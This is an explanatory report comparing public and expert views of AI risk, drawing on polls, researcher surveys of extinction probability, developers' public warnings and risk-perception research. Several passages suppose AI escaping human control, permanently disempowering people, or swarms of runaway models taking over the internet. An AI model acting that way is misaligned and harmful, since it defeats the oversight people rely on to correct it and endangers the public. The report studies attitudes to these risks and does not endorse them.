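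The United States may not be able to both slow AI development and stay ahead of China. The AP-NORC results suggest that people care more about slowing down, since slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control. However, respondents rated each goal separately, and the poll did not ask whether they would slow AI even if China overtook the United States.

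Support for more regulation is broad and includes people who like AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March 2026 that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. Even among those with a very positive view of AI, 43% said too little and 4% too much, although that group had only 84 respondents. In the overall sample, 52% said the federal government should lead on regulation, 15% said the states should, and a third were not sure. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac University's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

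Opinion about future rules is less firm than these figures imply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, includes a 2025 survey of all fifty states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project. In it, 41% of respondents feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% feared that it would go too far, and about a third were not sure.

Many Americans also doubt that the government or companies will handle AI well. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

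### AI in the midterm elections

According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms told its exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. But about nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and a similar share said so of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick their single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

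Opposition to data centres is also an imperfect measure of worry about AI risk. In March, 65% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll opposed having one built in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs among their reasons, 64% water use and 41% noise. A voter can object to a higher power bill without having a view on whether AI will escape human control. The exit polls did find a link with wider attitudes to AI. The majority of voters, who thought AI does more harm than good, opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them.

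CBS News says that opposition to data centres benefited Democratic candidates, and candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made the issue central to their campaigns. Most opponents voted Democratic, but they may have done so because of prices or the president. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so the issue evidently did not override party for them. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, so voters also had no obvious way to reward the better one. AI had become a real political issue by these elections, but the results don't show that it decided any seats.

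### Why other countries are more hopeful

Worry also jumped in other countries in 2023 and then levelled off, a pattern close to that in Pew's American surveys. Each year Ipsos asks people in many countries whether products that use AI make them nervous. Stanford HAI gives the share who agreed as 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The list of countries changed over that period, so small changes in the share mean little. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in such products also rose, from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, when Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries.

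South-East Asians are among the most hopeful about AI. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more people were excited than nervous, while North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed were less concerned than Americans. Stanford HAI reports that 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, whereas more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

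These attitudes can change quickly. Nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks grew by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025, although both countries remained less hopeful than much of Asia.

**Trust in government** fits the pattern best. Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. In Singapore 81% did, as did 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in Great Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. It makes sense that people fear a technology less when they expect someone competent to control it.

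Trust in government and optimism about AI are loosely related, though. Only 32% of Japanese respondents trusted their government on AI, yet most expected AI to create jobs. The measure of trust is also unreliable, because Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their government on AI in the same year that Ipsos found 31%. And people who feel their country is doing well may be optimistic about both its government and its technology, without either opinion causing the other.

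A tendency to agree with survey statements could make a country look both hopeful and trusting, but it would also make more people agree that AI makes them nervous. Fewer than half of respondents in China and Indonesia, the countries with the highest levels of excitement, said AI makes them nervous, so this tendency can't explain the results there.

Poverty alone evidently doesn't make people optimistic about AI. Many of the hopeful countries are poorer than the United States, but Singapore is also hopeful and is one of the richest countries in the world. Within the United States, hope rises with income. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 60% of adults in households earning more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% in households earning under $50,000. Expecting to share in the gains might make people more optimistic,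 but none of these surveys tests that directly.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. They found that more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. Sampling probably exaggerates this contrast, since Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

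Suppose, for example, that 60% of a country's well-off people and 26% of its poor people are hopeful, as in the two American income groups. If a fifth of the population is well off, the true national figure is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 26, or about 33%. An online survey in which four-fifths of respondents are well off would report 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 26, or about 53%. The 20-point difference would come entirely from who was online. The Melbourne researchers say that the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education, which suggests that sampling isn't the whole explanation. But the adjustment can't account for the views of people who never go online. Sampling is a much weaker explanation in Singapore, where nearly everyone has internet access.

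Extinction would spare no country, so a difference in its likelihood can't explain why Indonesians and Americans differ in how much they worry about AI. A difference in stakes could explain it, because losing a job to AI is worse where the government offers no help. The gap could also come from what people have heard about AI, or from how they feel about their country generally. Neither Americans' worry nor Singaporeans' calm is therefore a reliable guide to how dangerous AI is.

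## What developers and other AI experts say about the risk

People who study AI or work on it are far more hopeful about it than the American public, but they also think a serious accident is more likely than the public does. Surveys that ask about particular harms don't support the conclusion that these experts have looked into the dangers and found them small.

### Hopes for the next twenty years

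The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew surveyed a probability sample of 5,410 American adults in August 2024. It also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, whom it defined as people living in the United States who had been authors or presenters at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2025).

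| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Have ever used a chatbot | 98% | 33% |
| Found chatbots extremely or very helpful (users only) | 61% | 33% |
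| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

Pew Research Center did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody has a count of American AI experts to weight them against. The first column therefore describes only the people who replied, who may not be typical of the profession. Still, the differences of 25 to 52 points on the first four questions are too large to dismiss as a result of who replied.

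The gap on personal benefit may exist partly because many people don't notice when they use AI. When Pew Research Center asked the experts how often Americans interact with AI, 79% said several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults thought they did so themselves. A person who doesn't know that her bank or social media feed uses AI won't count it as a benefit. The experts also chose careers in AI, which people who expected little good from it would have been less likely to do.

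None of the questions in the table mentions extinction or loss of control, so a researcher could expect AI to cure several cancers, put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten, and truthfully tell Pew that she is more excited than concerned. Many AI scientists seem to hold such mixed views. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

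### Harms that both groups recognise

O'Donovan and his colleagues at University College London ran their own larger survey in June and July 2024. They wrote to 99,516 researchers around the world who had recently published papers on AI, and analysed 4,260 replies. Of these researchers, 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics.

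Most of that difference comes from how the two groups see AI's benefits. Over a third of the British public (36%) didn't believe that AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. But when the two groups picked likely harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people. The comparison is rough because the researchers were surveyed globally and the public only in Britain, although O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers working in Britain answered much like the rest.

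The two groups disagree more about whether companies may train AI on other people's work without asking. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Of those who work on AI, 31% were in favour of such training, compared with 4% of the public. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the sample is small and some of the public respondents came from Reddit and a website where people trade survey answers. But the direction of the difference makes sense because, as Loakman and Lin point out, people who build AI may advance their careers by using the material freely, while many of the people who wrote or drew it see their jobs under threat.

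### Asking researchers about extinction

Most figures about what "AI researchers" think about the risk of human extinction come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran the same survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part.

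In one version of the extinction question, researchers estimated how likely it was that further progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. The question gave no time frame. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it in 2023. Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

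Those results are now out of date, because AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

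The doubling of the median overstates how much researchers' views changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more. If 49% had, the median would have been the next popular answer down, which may well have been 5%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two points.

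The spread of answers matters more than the median. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for the 2024 survey. A quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more, with some answering 100%. Hanania concludes that an outsider can't defer to the field because its members disagree. They do disagree about the number, but three-quarters of them gave at least 1%, and few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. The respondents therefore agree more widely that the danger is worth taking seriously than they do about its size.

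Experts agree much less about what to do. Portfolio reports that 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but when AI Impacts asked what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than at present, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Those answers predate the events of 2026. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly four in ten wanted the most advanced systems slowed down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently writing about the same survey, says that more than half wanted to slow or stop them. With so few respondents, this is only a hint that the mood has changed.

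### Why critics distrust the extinction figure

Some critics object to asking the question at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 survey for framing that pushed respondents towards seeing AI as an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the survey treats researchers as though their knowledge of AI let them predict the future, and that a single probability conceals how uncertain they are and how much their worries vary.

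The 2024 survey contains good evidence for part of this criticism. AI Impacts asked some researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 2042. It asked others when every occupation could be automated, and their answer was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so two dates 56 years apart are hard to reconcile. Portfolio reports that the survey's own researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large. If the wording of a question can move forecasts by half a century, respondents may not have a settled probability of extinction either. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that in 2023 the share who gave more than a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment ranged from 41% to 51%, depending on the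 wording.

The low response rate is another weakness. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI never opened the invitation. If only 30% of those who ignored the 2024 survey would have given a figure of 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who answered, the share among everyone invited would be 0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 30, or about 32%. The true median would then be well below 10%. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to critics that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand how she runs it.

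Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results when the topic is obvious from the start. At a public Harvard event about existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question before the talks began, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. AI Impacts' respondents are very different from that audience, but self-selection could have affected their answers too, to a lesser degree.

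O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most, and then sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

People often cite that 3% in reply to the extinction surveys, but it understates concern about long-run risk. The team sorted answers into about fifty categories, and several besides existential risk cover similar ground. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, accounted for 4% of answers, advanced AI for 2%, and the disempowerment of humanity for 1%. Adding these to existential risk gives about 10%, though the true share may be lower because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. On that count, long-run risk is about as common a main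 worry as malicious use.

Like the voters in Jain's poll, researchers can take the possibility of extinction seriously and still worry more about other things. In the AI Impacts survey, half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and 46% found a powerful AI with badly chosen goals substantially or extremely concerning. But 83% said the same about AI making it easy to spread false information such as deepfakes, and 77% about the manipulation of public opinion. The American public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

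### The same question for experts and the public

Few surveys have asked experts and the public for the probability of the same event by the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute did so between 19 May and 10 June 2026, when it surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports each group's median estimate of the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts said 62%, the superforecasters 70% and the public 35%.

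On this question, experts think harm is much more likely than the public does, and superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI to protect, think it is even more likely. The most common expectation was a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

The public may have given a lower figure because it expects less of the technology. Portfolio reports that, across the institute's surveys, the public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. For instance, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. People who doubt that AI will run much have less reason to expect a disaster when it fails. They can still think AI is bad for society, because lost jobs and lazy thinking don't require a very capable AI or a single dramatic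 event.

The institute also asked about a far worse event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. It published no figure for the public on this question, but the experts' answers can be set beside those from other surveys:

| Who answered | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, June 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | About 15% |
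| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (AI Impacts) | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 10% |

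The public's median is the highest in the table, even though extinction is the narrowest of the three events. Taken at face value, it means ordinary Americans think extinction is at least as likely as researchers do, but it is hard to reconcile with the public's 35% for the accident. If both figures were firm beliefs, people would think that in a large share of the futures where AI kills 50 people, it also kills everybody. The two figures come from different samples, taken three years apart, and cover different periods. Even so, many people who gave a high figure for extinction were most likely expressing alarm or guessing. The experts' answers are more consistent. They rated the smaller event far more likely than the larger one, and their estimates for the larger one depended on how fast AI improves.

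Other expert panels can give very different estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. The panel of 272 AI experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 types of risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a major harm event by 2031 at 25% at most, even though 50 deaths were enough to count as one.

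The 24 risks overlap, so the true combined figure would be below 85%. Some, such as inequality and environmental harm, could cost $100 billion gradually, without a single event that a forecaster would count. Both points narrow the gap, but probably not enough to treat either panel's figure as precise.

### Developers' own warnings

AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading developers, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it drew names from. Evidence about developers' views therefore comes mostly from individuals who chose to speak. Several of them spoke at length in September 2026.

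Early that month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

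Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies whether AI systems will act as people intend, backed him up and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal estimate, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. He fears much more capable systems, which he says nobody yet has a plan to control. His estimate is far above the median on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Even assuming rapid progress, those experts gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050.

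The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

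These numbers aren't directly comparable. Williams's figure assumes that nobody acts, so his overall estimate could be much lower if he expects governments or companies to step in. Irving's covers all of future time. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for a developer, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. But he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

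The head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, an agreement among companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian article about the Politico poll, Amodei also worried about a more immediate danger than extinction, that a swarm of runaway AI models could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would pass the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a major harm event even if nobody died.

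Not everyone at the top of the industry agrees. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that same month that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also said Meta had delayed its own Muse AI launch over safety concerns, so his position was roughly that a company can hold back a model when it has a reason to.

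Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees about the technology. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, these models won't become the superhuman systems that Hubinger fears, even if companies keep making them larger. They could still be used for fraud or break a power grid. A fair number of researchers share some of his doubt. In the October Cybernews survey, 52% thought AI as capable as a well-trained person across most intellectual tasks would need a fundamental breakthrough, though 22% thought such AI already existed.

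### Why outspoken staff may not be typical

Coxon described different attitudes at OpenAI and Anthropic, though he also wrote about "the people building AI" as if they held one view. The International Business Times quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them well. If he is right, surveys at the two companies could give very different results.

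Resignations and interviews can't establish what the average employee thinks, because alarmed people have more reason to speak. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 200 are very worried about extinction. If one in 20 of the very worried employees speaks out and one in 400 of the others does, the public hears from 12 people, ten of them very worried, even though only a fifth of the staff are.

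Interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, show how this happens in practice. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recorded 22 conversations with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12. Palisade says the group isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and safety staff are over-represented. Safety staff often took the job because they already thought the danger was great. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Coxon is a partial exception, since his job was to make models more capable.

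Open letters such as *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, have the same limitation, because only people who agree with a letter sign it.

An employee's silence is also hard to interpret, because she may think the danger is small or may want to keep her job. Coxon claimed that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. When Palisade asked Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind whether the warnings were marketing, she told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. It isn't obvious whether these pressures lead people in the industry to overstate or understate the risk on balance.

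The surveys of researchers are only a little help in judging whether Hubinger's estimate is ordinary or extreme among his colleagues. About 23% of O'Donovan's respondents worked in industry or for governments, and those in companies were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But "companies" includes any firm whose staff publish AI papers, from a car maker to a start-up. Answering the question would require an anonymous survey of a random sample of employees at the leading developers.

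### Which risks worry each group more

Experts worry less than the public about AI's effects on everyday life and work. The public is more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs and much less likely to expect any personal benefit. But experts think major accidents and attacks are considerably more likely than the public does. The two groups differ little on disinformation, misuse of data and cybercrime.

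The evidence about extinction is weaker. The public's median estimate was somewhat higher than the researchers', but the public's figure is uncertain and the researchers' answers range from almost zero to certainty. The developers who have spoken out give estimates at or above the researchers' median, often over a much shorter period. Their warnings are good evidence that some people with inside knowledge are very frightened. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues feel the same, so nobody can yet say whether chatbot users worry about extinction more or less than developers do.

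## How people judge a danger they have not studied

Nobody knows how many people AI will kill, so chatbot users have to judge the danger without that number. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, when people were arguing about nuclear power. Their work helps explain why experts and the public disagree about AI, though some of their ideas fit the data better than others.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

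The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked lay people and specialists to rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies, including handguns, commercial aviation and nuclear power. They compared the ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths from each. The specialists' ratings followed the estimated deaths closely, while the lay people's followed them only loosely. Slovic (1987) summarised this work in the journal *Science*.

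The lay people judged risk by more than the number of deaths. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* describes how Slovic's group had people rate the thirty hazards on nine characteristics. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

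The nine characteristics overlap. For instance, if people tend to rate the same hazards as both uncontrollable and catastrophic, one scale can cover both. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters, and identified two main scales, plus a third for the number of people exposed. **Dread** is high for risks that are fatal, catastrophic, involuntary, unfairly distributed, hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations. **Unfamiliarity**, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high for risks that are new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, a set of course notes on Slovic's paper, gives nuclear power as an example of a risk that people dread and X-rays as one that they don't.

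People's dread of a danger can be far out of proportion to the number of deaths it causes. According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, people saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, but had few such worries about cars, which kill far more people every year.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. That is plausible, but the description comes from earlier work, and the study did not ask people to rate AI on Slovic's scales. Where AI falls on those scales also depends on which AI people have in mind. A chatbot is new, but people choose to use it, can stop at any time, and rarely die as a result, so it should score low on dread. An AI that escaped human control would score near the top of both scales. Americans most often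 think of chatbots first when they think of AI, so many people may be rating something they don't dread.

Slovic's specialists could consult counts of known victims for handguns and air travel, although for nuclear power they had to rely on uncertain calculations. AI experts know more than lay people about how the systems work, but they have no death statistics for a loss of control, so they can't rank the extreme risks by past deaths.

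### Judging risk from a feeling

The more useful people think a technology is, the safer they tend to think it is. But risk and benefit need not be opposed. Powerful drugs, for example, often have both large benefits and serious side effects.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people judge a thing's risks and benefits from their general feeling about it, a shortcut the paper called the affect heuristic. If they like the thing, they rate its benefit high and its risk low. The idea was tested in two experiments.

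In the first experiment, people judged risks and benefits under time pressure, which limits analysis and should make them rely more on their feelings. As predicted, the link between high benefit and low risk got stronger.

In the second study, Finucane and colleagues gave people information designed to make them feel better or worse about a technology such as nuclear power. People told that the benefits were large then judged the risks to be smaller, and people told that the risks were large judged the benefits to be smaller. This result is the more important of the two because the researchers chose what information people received, so it shows cause and effect.

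The original estimate was imprecise. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a later replication, gives the original correlation between risk and benefit as −0.74, with a plausible range from −0.92 to −0.30. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one always falls by a fixed amount for each unit the other rises, and 0 that they have no such relationship.) The replication's two larger studies, covering three technologies, reproduced the main result but not every part of the pattern.

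Suppose a man finds that ChatGPT writes excellent letters to his landlord. This should, if anything, make him a little more worried about long-run risk. People who fear a loss of control are afraid of AI becoming very capable, and good letters are evidence, however slight, that it is becoming more capable. He therefore shouldn't take the letters as a sign that AI is unlikely to escape human control, though inferring safety from usefulness might be reasonable for a kettle, since a well-made kettle is usually both. These experiments cannot show whether using chatbots actually reassures people.

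### How experts and the public rated 71 scenarios

The most detailed comparison of these judgements for AI is *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), from RWTH Aachen University in Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years, such as "destroys many jobs" and "improves our health". Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements for how likely the development was, how risky it was for the participant personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be overall. The researchers called this last rating the development's value.

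They recruited a German sample chosen to match the population in age, gender, socioeconomic status and region. After removing incomplete and careless responses, they had 1,100 members of the public (the paper's abstract says 1,110). They found 119 academic experts, about two-thirds of them in Germany, through their own contacts, published email addresses and referrals. The figures here come from the preprint; a peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026.

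The researchers converted the six possible answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which neighbouring answers are 40 points apart.

| Average over all 71 scenarios | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial, but even they rated the average scenario slightly negative. The differences are modest. The largest, on benefit, is about half a step on the answer scale.

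The averages also hide large disagreements about particular scenarios:

| Within ten years | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| AI drives cars by itself | 69 | 60 | 36 | −11 |
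| AI decides on medical treatments | 30 | 47 | 46 | 13 |
| AI improves our health | 20 | 69 | 5 | −19 |

Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so an expert figure in this table could easily be off by 20 points, but the 56-point gap on the destruction of humanity is too large to be chance. The experts thought destruction within ten years was much less likely than the public did, but they rated misuse of AI by criminals as both likelier and riskier than the public did. More than half of these academics described their knowledge of AI as basic or "well-informed" rather than expert, so their lower ratings for extinction are weak evidence of what developers think.

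Some of the ratings fit Slovic's findings. The public saw far more risk than the experts did in letting AI drive cars or choose medical treatments, where people give up control to a machine. Other ratings are hard to explain by dread. No event could be more catastrophic or less voluntary than the destruction of humanity, yet the public rated it less risky than AI making hiring and firing decisions (58). Across all 71 scenarios, the public's ratings of risk were almost unrelated to their ratings of likelihood, so doubt that humanity would be destroyed may not explain the low rating either.

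Careless answers may be a better explanation. The public gave the destruction of humanity an average overall value of −43, where −100 was the most negative answer, so at least a quarter of the people who rated it must have chosen something less negative. Some of them may have had a sincere reason, but more were probably hurrying. The median participant finished the questionnaire in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each rating.

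The evidence for the affect heuristic is stronger. People who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk in it, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. Squaring these correlations shows that the two ratings share about 41% of their variation among the public and 9% among experts. Experts apparently find it easier to regard AI as both useful and dangerous, as Bao and colleagues' survey of AI scientists also suggested.

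The public saw risk even in outcomes that sound entirely good. On average, it rated the risk of AI creating many jobs at 29 and the risk of AI making many people richer at 25, whereas the experts rated both as low-risk. A general unease about AI would produce this pattern, because it would affect every rating.

The layout of the questionnaire might have exaggerated the correlation. The preprint lists the favourable answer first on all three scales (low risk, useful, positive). If participants saw the scales in that order, someone who ticked the same side of every scale without reading would appear to think AI safe, useful and good, or dangerous, useless and bad. Brauner and colleagues removed people who answered very fast or failed an attention check, which should have caught many of them, though probably not all.

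### How much risk counts against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also wanted to know whether risk or benefit matters more to people's overall opinion of AI. They used linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict one rating from others. With 100% written as 1, the results were:

Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

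If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, the equation predicts that that person's overall opinion will be 3.6 points lower. For two experts, the difference would be only about 2 points. Dividing the risk weight by the benefit weight gives 0.51 for the public and 0.31 for the experts, hence the study's headline result that risk counts half as much as benefit for the public and a third as much for experts.

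"Destroys many jobs" makes a useful example because the two groups rated its risk almost equally, the public at 48.7 and the experts at 46.4. On benefit the public gave it −13.6 and the experts +13.0. The weights describe differences between people's average ratings, so applying them to one scenario is only an illustration. For the public, the predicted value is:

−0.036 − (0.361 × 0.487) + (0.703 × −0.136) = −0.31

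That is −31 on the original scale, close to the −33.5 that the public actually gave. For the experts it is:

−0.101 − (0.195 × 0.464) + (0.623 × 0.130) = −0.11

The experts' actual rating was +2.9. The equation's prediction is off by 14 points, but so few experts rated the scenario that an error of that size could be chance.

If the experts kept their own ratings of risk and benefit but weighed them as the public does, the prediction would be −0.036 − (0.361 × 0.464) + (0.703 × 0.130), which is again −0.11. The difference in weights therefore does not change the result. In this example, the public is predicted to dislike the loss of jobs more because it sees less benefit in it.

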